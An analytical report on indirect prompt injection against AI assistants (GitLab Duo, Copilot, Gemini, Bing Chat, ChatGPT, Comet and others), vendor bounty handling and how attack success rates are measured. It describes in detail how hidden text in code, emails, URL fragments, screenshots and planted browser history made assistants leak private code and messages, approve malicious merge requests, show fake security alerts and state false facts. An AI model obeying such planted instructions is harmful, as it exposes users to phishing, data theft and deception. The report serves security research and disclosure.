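Programmers use the website GitLab to store code and review each other's changes. Its assistant, Duo, answers questions about the page the programmer is viewing, which may contain work by strangers. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published in May 2025, reports that Duo responded to hidden instructions in every place the researchers tried: source code, comments, the notes that accompany saved changes, and the descriptions of bugs and merge requests (proposals to change a project's code).

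The researchers hid the instructions from people in several ways, such as encoding them as unusual characters or using GitLab's support for mathematical formulas to print them in white. One hidden instruction made Duo recommend code that included a malicious package. A package is ready-made code that a programmer adds to a project, so anyone who accepted the suggestion would have run the attacker's software. Legit Security also reports that attackers could make Duo approve a malicious merge request, or describe a dangerous link as safe and so send the user to a fake login page.

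The approval may be the most troubling of these results. A programmer who asks Duo to review a stranger's code is using it as a safeguard, but the stranger writes part of what Duo reads. The programmer also can't tell a false approval from a true one by looking at it, whereas they can look up the name of a suggested package.

The researchers also got Duo to display malicious links behind Markdown labels, which needed no fault in the renderer. But they did find a fault when they noticed that Duo's answers appeared line by line. The software converted each piece of an answer into HTML, the code for web pages, before it had the whole answer, so a tag that should have appeared as harmless text could become a working part of the page. A filter removed the most dangerous tags but let others through, including those for images and forms.

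### Private text inside the answer

Both Copilot and Duo could read material that the attacker couldn't, and in both cases the researchers got some of that material into the displayed answer. Permiso's email directed Copilot to look for the user's recent Teams messages with a particular colleague. The attack then proceeded in steps:

1. The user asked for a summary of the email.
2. Copilot took up the planted instruction and announced that it would search for the Teams messages.
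3. Copilot placed content from those messages in the address of a link supplied by the attacker.
4. The summary displayed the link as part of the security alert.

A click would have sent that content to the attacker. Permiso observed the search and the finished link, but describes the final transfer as realistic rather than guaranteed. Microsoft's link protection or a company's own rules might have blocked it. Copilot also announced the search on screen, and an attentive user might have wondered why an email from outside the company involved Teams messages.

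Duo's renderer allowed data to be stolen without a click from the user. Legit Security hid an instruction in a public project and had a user ask Duo an ordinary question about a file there. Duo fetched code from one of the user's private projects, encoded it and wrote it into the address of an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it sent the code to the attacker's server. The researchers decoded the request and recovered the private changes, demonstrating the theft from start to finish. They argue that confidential bug reports could leak in the same way.

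### Harm, user action and fault

In the table, the model is at fault if it followed an instruction from someone with no authority to give one. The renderer is also at fault if displaying the same answer differently would have prevented the harm or made it much less likely.

| Case | Kind of harm | What the user did first | What the harm still required | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's password warning | Impersonation and phishing | Clicked to summarize an email, or received an automatic summary | A call to the number | Model |
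| Copilot's security alert | Impersonation and phishing | Asked for a summary | A click, then entering a password | Model, with help from the renderer |
| Copilot's link containing Teams content | Data theft through the answer | Asked for a summary | A click | Both |
| Gemini's spoken abuse | Abusive content and a false fact | Asked about upcoming events | Nothing | Model |
| Gemini's investment tip | Covert promotion | Asked about events, then said thanks | A decision to invest | Model |
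| Duo's malicious package | Dangerous guidance | Asked for help with code | Using the suggested code | Model |
| Duo's image address | Data theft through the answer | Asked about a file | Nothing | Both |

Every user in these cases made a routine request. Their later choices varied much more, and those choices determine how much caution can protect a user. Someone who never calls a number from a summary is safe from the Gemini warning, but caution would not have prevented the abuse or stopped the private code from leaking through Duo.

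GitLab stopped Duo from displaying images and forms that point to outside sites, which closed the route for the stolen code. This change would not block a suggestion to install a malicious package, because the suggestion is ordinary text. Legit Security says GitLab also fixed the prompt injection, but describes only the change to the display. Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* said a risk remained after the display was fixed. GitLab's own documentation page, *Security threats in agentic systems*, still lists merge requests, code comments and files as sources of malicious instructions that can reach its AI agents.

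For Copilot, the evidence about the renderer is indirect. Permiso says Microsoft identified the display and handling of links in certain apps as contributing factors. The entry in GCVE (2026), a public database of software flaws, supports this. It lists twenty affected apps, nearly all for phones and tablets, with the version that repairs each one. These updates suggest that Microsoft changed how the apps display answers. Microsoft may also have changed the model or its filters, which it could do on its servers without updating any app.

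The Gemini email also relied on a weakness in the step that collects the message, where Gmail hid the white text from the reader but passed it to the model. Figueroa recommends removing invisible text before the model receives it, which would stop this version of the attack even if the model follows instructions it finds in emails. It wouldn't have stopped the invitations, because their instructions were in the event titles.

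All these attacks relied on instructions to the assistant, and none used only a false statement, like the wrong ferry number. If an assistant accurately summarized a dishonest email, a researcher would have a hard time reporting that to Google or Microsoft as a flaw.

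## Demonstrations against browser assistants

To attack someone through an email assistant, a fraudster needs the person's address and a message that gets past the spam filter. A browser assistant reads the pages its user opens, so the fraudster can put text on a page and wait for visitors. The text can also arrive through a site the fraudster doesn't control, such as in a reader's comment or in the link to the site. Since 2025, several security companies have tried these routes on finished browsers. Like the researchers who attacked email assistants, they mostly recorded that an attack had worked without counting how often.

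### Bing Chat in 2023

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show that a web page could steer a browser assistant's answers. The demonstration used Bing Chat, an early Microsoft assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and was available in a sidebar of the Edge browser. Microsoft has long since replaced Bing Chat, so the results don't describe current products.

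Bing could see the open page only if the user had allowed it. Kai Greshake told Vice that Bing then read some of the current tab's content when a conversation began, so the user didn't have to ask about the page. In one session, a researcher playing the user asked only about the next day's weather. Bing answered, then followed the instructions hidden in the page and chatted about the user's plans and work until the user gave a name. It put the name into a link and urged the user to open it.

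The researchers hid their instructions in comments in a page's code, which browsers don't display. They obtained several kinds of unsafe output:

- Bing denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and misreported an article it had found in a search. Without the hidden instructions, it summarized the same article correctly.
- On instructions to avoid *The New York Times*, Bing listed the newspaper among its links but left it out of a news summary. When the researchers asked about the paper, Bing said it had lost its credibility, and cited an article about Twitter removing the paper's verification mark.
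- Bing slipped undisclosed advertising into an answer.
- Bing told the user they had won a gift card and had to verify their account to claim it. The instructions hadn't said how to persuade the user, and Bing added a deadline of its own accord.

In another test, the instructions made Bing replace the letters of its search terms with lookalikes from other alphabets, so the search returned irrelevant pages. Bing sometimes made up an answer anyway and cited those pages.

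Greshake and colleagues kept the hostile pages on their own computers to avoid exposing other people to them. They reported no success rates, though they said their instructions often worked on the first attempt. They admitted that some of the false answers were too blatant to fool many people. In the tests, Bing ended a conversation when a user typed a known trick for getting around its rules, but the same trick worked when it came from a page.

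Some observers saw the danger immediately. On March 1, 2023, *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* (Willison, 2023) called feeding chatbots text from untrusted sources "a huge recipe for trouble".

### Instructions in a link to a genuine site

Greshake's attack required control of a page. *HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025) describes an attack, published by the network security company Cato Networks in November 2025, that leaves the page unchanged. The attack uses the fragment, the part of a web address after a "#", which usually tells the browser which part of a page to scroll to. The browser does not send the fragment to the website.

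The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker takes the address of a genuine site, adds "#" and some instructions, and circulates the link.
2. The victim opens the link, and the genuine page loads as usual.
3. The victim asks the browser's assistant a question.
4. The browser puts the full address in the context, including the fragment.
5. The assistant follows the instructions in its answer.

The website's owner can't detect this, because the site's logs contain only the address without the instructions. A company that monitors its network traffic can't detect it either, at least until the victim clicks something in the answer. The instructions remain in the address bar, but few people read to the end of a long address.

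Simonovich tried six scenarios on three assistants, using demonstration sites. The table gives the results.

| Scenario | Comet | Copilot in Edge | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Browser 138.0.7204.158, assistant build 8107 | Browser 139.0.3405.102, Copilot in "Quick response" mode | Browser 139.0.7258.128, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| A bank's page: fake support number and chat link | Both appeared | Text appeared; the link asked for confirmation | Text appeared; the link often led to a Google search |
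| A bank's page: theft of account details in the background | Details reached the attacker's server | Not observed | Not observed |
| A finance page: invented news about a share | Appeared | Appeared; links asked for confirmation | Appeared; some links led to a search |
| A product page: steps that install malware or open the user's device to the attacker | Steps and direct links appeared | Steps appeared; links asked for confirmation | Steps appeared; links often led to a search |
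| A medicine's page: altered dose | Appeared | Appeared | Appeared; some links led to a search |
| A bank's page: link to a false login page | Appeared | Appeared; the link asked for confirmation | Appeared; the link often led to a search |

All three assistants displayed the attacker's text in every scenario that depended on the displayed answer. They differed only in the background theft of data. Comet could fetch web addresses on its own, and it attached the user's details to an address the attacker had supplied. Copilot and Gemini avoided this theft because the tested versions showed no such ability. That limitation did not protect a user who asked how much medicine to take. Neither did the altered links in Chrome or the confirmation box in Edge, because a wrong dose can harm a user who never clicks a link.

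In most of the scenarios, the URL fragment gave the assistant an order. Simonovich's example for the false login page instead contains a notice to the bank's customers with a link, and no explicit instruction to the assistant. If the assistant passed the notice on, it mistook part of a web address for information from the bank, an error closer to repeating false information than to obeying an order.

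The same prompts failed on Claude for Chrome and on Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Simonovich doesn't say why. Another wording might succeed if the models received the fragment and ignored it, but no wording will work if these products leave the fragment out of the context. Atlas came out about two months after he had reported the flaw in the other three products, so its developers had more time to prepare.

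Simonovich claims that the attack is far more likely to succeed than traditional phishing, because the victim is on a site they trust. His tests can't support this. For the attack to do harm, several things have to happen in turn:

P(harm) = P(opens link) × P(asks assistant) × P(answer contains attacker's text) × P(acts on it)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The tests give evidence only about the third. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of recipients open the link, 20% of those ask the assistant something, 90% of the answers contain the attacker's text and 30% of the readers act on it. The attack then harms 0.54% of recipients. An ordinary phishing link that 10% of recipients open would harm the same share if 5.4% of those who opened it entered their passwords. Which method is more effective depends mainly on how often people consult the assistant and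 believe it, and Cato measured neither.

The flaw is well established. Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it has reason to stress the danger, but Microsoft confirmed the problem, and both Microsoft and Perplexity said they had fixed it before Cato published. Google had not changed Gemini by then. Two weeks later, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), a post from Google's browser security team, called indirect prompt injection the main new threat to agentic browsers, whose assistants can also act for the user.

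### A false fact with a cover story

An assistant can't know today's share prices without looking them up, so it is not surprising that false news fooled three of them. A famous fact should be harder to make an assistant contradict. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026 by the software security testing company Trail of Bits, describes how the company's researchers got an assistant to contradict one.

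They put their text in a PDF and in a gist, a page for sharing short pieces of text on the programmers' site GitHub. The text in the gist had four parts. The first was a fake reminder of the assistant's own rules, which said that the assistant served a company and, for security reasons, should prefer a supplied "company context" to outside sources. The second gave sample questions with the right way to handle them. The third was the "company context" itself, a false history in which the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin walked on the Moon in July 1961. The fourth told the assistant to describe the document as a guide to butterflies if anyone asked for a summary.

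The assistant then claimed that Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. With the same technique, the researchers got a recommendation for a nonexistent company that supposedly cuts the cost of training AI a hundredfold.

The invented policy probably contributed much to the attack's success because it resembled a sensible precaution. A developer might well tell an assistant to trust a company's files over the open web. The sample questions also helped the attacker by limiting the damage to subjects the "company context" covered. One sample question fell outside that context, and the assistant could use the internet as usual to answer it. A user who tested the assistant on other subjects would have found nothing wrong. However, Trail of Bits doesn't report any trials with parts of the text removed. The false history alone might have been enough, especially for the fictitious company, since the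 model had no information to contradict the claim.

The easiest check for a suspicious user is to ask the assistant what the document contains, and the cover story defeats that check. It works only on people who rely on the assistant for this, because anyone who opened the gist would have seen that it had nothing to do with butterflies.

Trail of Bits compares the attack to reflected cross-site scripting, an old attack on websites. Suppose a shop's search page repeats the customer's search words above the results. An attacker makes a link to that page with program code in place of the search words. When a customer opens the link, the shop's server copies the code into the page, and the customer's browser runs it as if the shop had written it. The code can change what the page displays or steal what the customer types. The attack is called "reflected" because the server sends the code from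 the link straight back to the customer's browser.

In both attacks, software treats a stranger's data as instructions, and the result appears somewhere the user trusts. HashJack resembles the older attack even more closely, since its instructions also travel in a link to a genuine site, although they never reach the site's server. Trail of Bits calls the two "functionally identical", which is too strong. Unlike a browser, which runs a script exactly as written every time, a model follows an instruction only some of the time. The shop can also reliably prevent the older attack by converting the special characters in the search words so that browsers display the code as text, but nobody has an equivalent conversion for ordinary prose.

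The researchers found these weaknesses in several browsers but named none, because the companies had declined to coordinate the disclosure. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the tests on the same products or find out whether the companies have fixed the weaknesses. The researchers mainly recommend extending the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops one website from reading another website's data, to assistants. This would do more to prevent data theft than to prevent false answers.

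### False alerts and live images in page summaries

Two months after putting a fake security alert into Copilot's email summaries, Permiso did the same with ChatGPT's summaries of web pages. In *ChatGPhish*, published in May 2026, the company added text to the introductory page of a GitHub project, then opened the page in Firefox, which has a menu item for asking ChatGPT to summarize a page.

ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary of the project, followed by a notice that someone had added a new device to the user's account, with a link to an outside site. The attacker had written the added text as a required layout, with one section for the summary and another for the notice, so the model could do what both the user and the attacker wanted in the same answer. A model may be more likely to follow such an instruction than one to abandon the task, and the user is less likely to suspect an answer that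 contains a good summary.

The researchers then varied the second section:

- In one version, it contained a QR code, which appeared in the answer as an image. A user who scans it opens the attacker's site on their phone. The browser's warnings about dangerous addresses don't apply there, and neither does a password manager on the computer, which would otherwise refuse to fill in a password on the wrong site.
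- In another, it contained an image whose address passed through a link-shortening service. ChatGPT's web page loaded the image automatically, and the attacker's server recorded the user's internet address, the type of browser and the time.
- On a page about Kosovo that the researchers hosted themselves, the link appeared under a heading for further resources. This looks less alarming than a security notice, and is harder to tell from an ordinary part of a summary.

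Attackers who host the page themselves already have the visitor's IP address, so they mainly learn from the image that the visitor asked ChatGPT about the page. On GitHub they would learn more, because GitHub doesn't normally give project owners their visitors' IP addresses. In slides for a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Greshake (2023) had already listed Markdown images as a way to send data out without a click.

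Permiso blames the renderer on ChatGPT's website, not Firefox, which only passes the page's content to ChatGPT. The renderer put working links and images from a stranger's page into the answer without labeling their source, so users couldn't tell them from links that ChatGPT had chosen. According to Permiso, any browser assistant that handles page content the same way would have the same flaw.

The argument is convincing for the images, since a renderer that refuses to load pictures from unknown sites stops both the QR code and the tracking. It is weaker for the alert. The model wrote the alert, so the fault is the model's as well as the renderer's, and the alert would still appear if the renderer displayed only plain text. The attacker could also replace the link with a phone number, as in the false Gmail warning. Labeling the links is difficult too, because the model's finished answer doesn't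 record where each address came from. The product would have to compare the answer with the page, and even then, a good summary may legitimately include links from the page.

### Comments, screenshots and a local model

The browser maker Brave has published the longest series of such tests, beginning with one on Comet in August 2025. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarize the page, the assistant opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address. It then requested a login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and code in a reply to the comment, so the commenter could take over the account.

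The same-origin policy stops Reddit's page from reading Gmail, but it didn't prevent this attack because Comet visited each site as the user, who was allowed to see both.

The demonstration shows that a stranger could take control of a summary request by commenting on someone else's site. The result was account theft, which is a hijacked action rather than a false answer. An assistant that follows a commenter's instructions to search the user's mail would probably also follow instructions to add a sentence to its summary, though Chaikin and Sahib didn't test this.

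Two further reports in October 2025 showed other ways to get instructions to browser assistants. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib wrote instructions in faint blue on a yellow background. People could hardly see the text, but when a user took a screenshot and asked Comet about it, the assistant read and followed the instructions. A filter that examines only a page's text would not find them.

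Another browser, Fellou, showed some resistance to hidden text but followed visible instructions. It also sent a page's content to its model when the user only asked it to go to the page, without requesting a summary. The third browser, Opera Neon, was then open only to early testers. Chaikin and Sahib report in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* that fully transparent text on a page made its assistant fetch the user's email address from their Opera account and send it to the attacker.

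Brave competes with all these companies and is developing an agent for its own browser. But Opera confirmed and fixed the flaw, and the researchers then checked the fix. In 2026, Mozilla also confirmed and fixed the flaw in Tabstack, the service whose agent sent the user's conversation to an attacker instead of summarizing a page.

Brave also published the notes that the Tabstack agent wrote as it worked. In them, the agent treats the hidden text as directions for producing the summary and never mentions a conflict with the user's request. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models confuse the sources of what they read. However, the notes are only weak evidence of the cause, because a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it produced its answer. Tabstack let developers add a written rule to restrain the agent, but did not set one by default.

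Running a model entirely on the user's own computer means that private text doesn't have to go to an outside company, but it doesn't prevent these attacks. Cotypist, the typing aid that suggested "banana" in a sentence about London's weather, runs its model locally. The attack still worked because the instructions were in a document on the same computer, and the model received them along with the user's typing. Brave argues that local models may even be at greater risk, because they are usually smaller and worse at recognizing malicious instructions. That is plausible, but one test of one program can't confirm it, and Zverev and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models were no better than smaller ones at separating instructions from data.

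Brave says the attack on Cotypist could also make it suggest the user's passwords or other login details. The suggestions would appear on the user's own screen, and the details would leak only if the user accepted one with a careless keystroke while writing to someone else. It is unclear whether Brave actually got Cotypist to suggest login details, because the post describes them as a result in one place and as a risk in another, and its illustration shows only the banana.

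### A false record of the user

In the browser attacks described so far, the harmful text reached the assistant from a page, link or document that the user had just opened or was working with. In an August 2026 demonstration, Zenity's researchers instead filled the browser history with invented visits. An attacker can use the history this way to prepare a false answer long before the user asks the question.

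Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* says the attack uses a 16-year-old browser feature and needs one click, by either the user or the assistant. The planted entries remain until someone clears the history by hand, according to Zenity, so the false record can remain after the page is gone and the user has forgotten opening it.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to recommend a health insurance plan, and the assistant consults a browsing history that contains a dozen fake searches about diabetes. It may recommend a plan for diabetics, or mention diabetes while a colleague is looking at the screen. The fake searches can have this effect without containing any instructions to the assistant. To prevent such errors, the browser would have to record which visits the user really made and give the assistant only those.

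Planted entries can also cause hijacked actions. Zenity reports that the technique got Copilot in Edge to leak the user's entire browsing history and Atlas to give the attacker access to a private code project. The company says it can also steer assistants toward phishing sites and toward recommendations the attacker chose.

Trail of Bits had described nearly the same attack in January, when its researchers found that some assistants could fill a user's history with illegal sites. They treated this as damage to the user's records and didn't discuss what an assistant might later say based on them. Neither SC Media's report on the Zenity tests nor Zenity's own summary quotes a false answer about a user, so there is better evidence that an attacker can plant history entries than there is of what the assistants then tell people.

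## How vendors classified the reported cases

Researchers who get an assistant to display a false answer usually tell the company that makes it before they publish. The company then classifies the report as a security flaw, a content problem, or the product working as designed. It normally fixes a security flaw, and may rate its severity and pay the researcher. It passes a content problem, such as an inaccurate or offensive answer, to the people who train the model. The records of the attacks on Chrome, Edge, Comet, ChatGPT and Copilot include all three classifications, sometimes for the same attack.

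### Three responses to HashJack

HashJack hides instructions in a link to a genuine site. Simonovich reported it to three companies in the summer of 2025 and later published the dates of their replies.

| | Gemini in Chrome | Copilot in Edge | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | August 23 | August 20 | July 30 |
| First decision | Low severity and not a vulnerability, by August 27 | Confirmed, September 12 | "Not Applicable", August 19 |
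| Later decision | "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", October 3 | None listed | Critical, October 10 |
| Fix | None by November 25 | October 27 | November 18 |
| Days from report to fix | Still open after 94 | 68 | 111 |

An engineer on Chromium, the project on which Chrome is built, reproduced the attack within two days, and Google didn't dispute that it worked. Google sent Simonovich to its abuse program, which took two days to close his second report as intended behavior. The timeline doesn't include Google's reasoning. Google may have meant that Chrome is supposed to give Gemini the full web address, but it is very unlikely to have meant that Gemini is supposed to show an attacker's support number on a bank's page.

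Perplexity's change of mind is harder to interpret. Simonovich couldn't reach the company at first, so he went through Bugcrowd, which runs bug-reporting programs for other companies. Bugcrowd closed the case because it saw no security impact, then reopened it two days later when he sent more scenarios. Nothing further happened until October 10, when Perplexity admitted mishandling the report and gave it the highest priority. Perplexity may have called the case critical because Comet, unlike the other two assistants, also leaked account details, but the timeline doesn't show which scenario persuaded it.

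Google and Microsoft can be compared more directly, because both of their assistants displayed the attacker's text without leaking data. Only Microsoft treated this as something to fix. It also told Simonovich that it had dealt with similar variants, but didn't describe the changes.

### Three labels for ChatGPhish

Permiso reported its attack on ChatGPT's page summaries to OpenAI through Bugcrowd on April 29, 2026. The next day, OpenAI marked the report "Not Reproducible" because it lacked detail. Permiso sent a fuller version on May 1, with screenshots and more steps. That version was first labeled "Not Applicable" and later marked as a duplicate of an earlier report.

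The final label means someone else had already told OpenAI about the problem. It doesn't show how serious OpenAI considered the problem or whether the company planned to fix it. Permiso's timeline lists a follow-up on May 7 about the phishing and tracking, but no fix before Permiso published on May 29. OpenAI could have changed ChatGPT's display later without announcing it.

### Why a false warning became "information disclosure"

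Microsoft moved faster on Permiso's report about Copilot's email summaries. It received the report on January 23, 2026, reproduced the attack by January 28 and finished releasing fixes on March 11, 47 days after the report. The next day it published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133 in CVE, a shared public catalog of software flaws in which Microsoft writes the entries for its own products. The entry, which appears in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), describes an attacker who can "disclose information over a network" but doesn't mention false warnings.

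Microsoft scored the flaw 7.1 out of 10, or "High", on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133 — M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* lists the components:

| Component | Rating | Meaning for this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker can work remotely, by email |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attack needs no unusual conditions |
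| Privileges required | None | The attacker needs no account on the victim's system |
| User interaction | Required | The victim has to act, for instance by requesting a summary and clicking a link |
| Scope | Unchanged | The direct damage stays within the system that has the flaw |
| Confidentiality | High | The attacker could obtain seriously sensitive information |
| Integrity | Low | The attacker could alter some data, with limited effect |
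| Availability | None | The product keeps working |

When the scope is unchanged, CVSS converts the other ratings into numbers and adds two parts:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each counts as 0.56 if High, 0.22 if Low and 0 if None. The impact of the Copilot flaw is therefore 4.22. The top four rows of the table have the values 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.62, which make the exploitability 2.84. The sum is just over 7.05, which CVSS rounds up to 7.1.

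If the email could add a false warning to the summary but couldn't reach private data, confidentiality would be None and, with everything else the same, the score would fall to 4.3 ("Medium"). Even if Microsoft raised integrity to High, the score would be only 6.5. CVSS has no component for what a reader believes, so a false warning that costs someone their savings can get the same score as a harmless catchphrase added to the summary.

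Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems also gives more weight to data theft than to deception. It rates a prompt injection as Critical if the attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without user interaction. If the user has to do something, such as click, the rating is Important. If the attacker can only influence the output, the classification assigns no severity and calls the result a "content-related issue", which Microsoft assesses separately.

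Permiso's email had produced both kinds of result, a false alert and a link containing text from Teams messages. Microsoft rated the flaw Important, and the link fits that definition because it needed a click. Microsoft didn't give its reasons in the entry, but the leak of Teams messages is the most likely explanation for the title. Under the same rules, Microsoft would probably have given the alert alone no severity rating and perhaps no CVE entry.

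STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-55145 — Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability*, a later entry, suggests that these titles are a poor guide to the harm. It rates the impact on confidentiality as High and on integrity as Low, the same as in the "information disclosure" entry, although "tampering" sounds closer to an altered answer. Its score of 6.3 is lower because the attacker needs an account with basic privileges. The description doesn't specify what the attacker could tamper with, so the entry can't count as a confirmed case of a false answer.

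### What the reward programs cover

Companies pay outside researchers for reports through bug bounties, and their rules on false answers are similar but not identical.

Google (2023) excluded misleading answers that people produced in their own sessions. It accepted injections into tools whose responses people use to make decisions that directly affect victims. A generous reading of that rule could have covered an altered medicine dose. On October 6, 2025, three days after closing the HashJack report, Google announced a separate bounty for AI products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are outside its scope. But heise online's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* reports that an injection qualifies if the victim can't see it and it changes the victim's account. Both reports could be right if Google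 classifies injections by their effect. An attack that changes an account or its data could then earn a reward, while one that changes only an answer would count as a content issue.

Google's program also covers attacks that help with phishing, but only if the attacker plants persistent HTML on a Google site and other users see it without a warning that a user wrote it. The false password warning in Gemini's email summaries probably would not qualify, because it was ordinary text in a summary for one recipient.

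Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version of Copilot. It excludes content-related issues, though researchers can still report them without payment under the heading "AI derived harm". Microsoft also ran a bounty for the workplace version from February 17 to March 18, 2026, open only to participants in a hacking event. That bounty excluded inaccurate or offensive content.

OpenAI's rules could cover more of these reports. In March, a month before Permiso reported ChatGPhish, OpenAI opened a bounty for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). An injection qualifies if it makes a user's agent perform a harmful action or leak sensitive information at least 50% of the time. OpenAI may also reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. ChatGPhish arguably qualified under that rule, since OpenAI could block outside images in summaries. But Permiso's timeline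 doesn't identify which OpenAI program handled the report.

The 50% threshold saves OpenAI from investigating results it can't reproduce, but it is a poor measure of danger. If 1,000 people ask for a summary of the same hostile page and the attack works 10% of the time, about 100 of them see the attacker's message.

Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 exclude problems with "model content and responses", including hallucinations (false statements a model makes up). Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* has a similar exclusion. Both give an email address for reporting safety problems. Neither mentions text planted by a third party, so read literally, the exclusions also cover false answers caused by a hostile web page.

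Researchers can also report such findings to 0DIN, the bounty program that published the attack on Gemini's email summaries. 0DIN rates prompt injections from Low to High and counts instructions hidden in outside data as prompt injections.

### Whether a false answer should count as a flaw

Google has given the fullest argument for keeping false answers out of bug bounties. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, ask people to report them with the product's feedback button, which records the model version and user context that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the answer and retrain the model. A bug bounty works best when an engineer can change some code and check that the fault has gone, but training may make a bad answer less common without removing it. Models also make many false statements with no attacker involved, and a program that paid for each one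 would soon have more reports than its staff could read.

This argument is convincing when a page just contains false information, like the ferry page with the wrong number, because there may be no code to correct. It is less convincing when a stranger's hidden instruction replaces the right number. The traveler won't press the feedback button unless they notice that the number is wrong. A researcher who planted the instruction knows exactly what caused the answer, but the button doesn't collect that information.

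The argument for including hidden instructions in bug bounties is that they let an attacker control the assistant's answer, much as cross-site scripting lets an attacker's code change what a genuine website displays. Microsoft pays up to $8,000 for a cross-site scripting flaw in Copilot. A hidden instruction can show the user the same false login link that such a flaw could, with little difference to the victim.

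HashJack also weakens the claim that false answers have no specific fix. Microsoft and Perplexity both found something to change, and a browser could leave the part of the address after the "#" out of the assistant's context. Bounty programs could reasonably accept a report when a stranger's hidden text repeatedly changes another user's answer and the change doesn't occur when that text is removed from the page. That rule would exclude the visible false statement on the ferry page but cover the hidden instruction there, as well as the false alerts in Copilot and Gemini, whether or not any data leaked.

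### Missing cases and interested parties

Reward rules affect what researchers look for. Microsoft (2025) calls data theft one of the most widely demonstrated effects of indirect prompt injection. This may be partly because vendors pay for reports of data theft but usually not for reports of false answers. Researchers who find a false answer have a reason to extend the attack to leak data before reporting it. Permiso's titles for its two ChatGPhish reports mentioned phishing, but both also claimed that data could leak.

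Many reports never become public. Kotsovinos and Flynn report that Google has paid over $430,000 in total for AI flaws, but they don't break that down by type of harm. Google says "we buy bugs, not silence" in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, but it pays only researchers who give it time to fix a flaw before they publish. After waiting, a researcher may decide that an old flaw isn't worth writing up. Companies can also fix a problem on their servers without telling anyone, so a missing announcement doesn't prove that a flaw remains. An announced fix may also be incomplete, as when Perplexity reported one for HashJack on October 27 but needed another three weeks to finish it.

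The Copilot entry also has limited information about real attacks. On March 16, 2026, only four days after the flaw became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

The timelines for HashJack and both Permiso attacks come from companies that sell security products. Cato's report ends by saying that its own products can block phishing sites and malware that the attack leads to. Permiso's pages advertise a service for protecting AI agents. These companies benefit if a flaw sounds serious and the vendor seems slow. Vendors have the opposite interest, because they don't have to fix "intended behavior" or pay a reward for a "content-related" report. The dates are probably reliable, since the vendors could easily contradict them, but the timelines leave out most of the vendors' reasoning.

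## Controlled experiments on how often answers turn harmful

Researchers measure how often a stranger's text changes an assistant's answer by repeating the same task many times under controlled conditions. Bug reports and fixes don't show how often this happens. Published rates range from 0% to 100%, partly because the models differ and partly because researchers count different things.

### Parts of an experiment

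The ferry page with the hidden order would make a simple experiment. It needs five parts:

- The clean task is the honest page, where the ferry company's number ends in 20, and a traveler's question about which number to call.
- The poisoned copy is the same page with one hidden sentence added.
- The target answer is the fraudster's number, which ends in 77.
- The judge decides whether each answer hits the target. A short program can search for a phone number, but a slanted summary usually needs a person or another language model with written criteria.
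- The control puts the clean page through the same model and the same judge.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model produces the result the attacker wanted:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

The control shows how much of the rate of harmful answers the attacker caused. Suppose 30 of 100 answers about a poisoned product page recommend the product, but 25 of 100 answers about the clean page also recommend it. The hidden text then accounts for only about 5 percentage points.

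Some real attacks fail this comparison. In 2025, readers found that several academic papers contained hidden requests for a favorable review, aimed at reviewers who use a language model to write their reviews. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a test of such text on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with five repetitions. The reviews were positive, but GPT-4o also praised the papers without the hidden text, so the praise was not evidence that the request had worked. GPT-4o ignored a further request to leave out the papers' weaknesses.

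### One success in ten tries

A hidden instruction that works in 5% of attempts has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of working at least once in ten independent attempts. Researchers testing the same model with the same text would therefore report 5% if they count single attempts, but 40% if they count a scenario as broken when any of ten attempts works. The single-attempt rate is relevant to a user who asks about one poisoned email, while the ten-attempt rate is relevant to an attacker who sends ten and needs only one to work.

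Real attempts are rarely independent, because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Suppose the attack works 10% of the time in half of the scenarios and never works in the rest. The single-attempt success rate is still 5%, but ten attempts per scenario now succeed at least once in 33% of scenarios, and no number of attempts can raise that share above 50%.

Published results show this flattening. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 against strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attack success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

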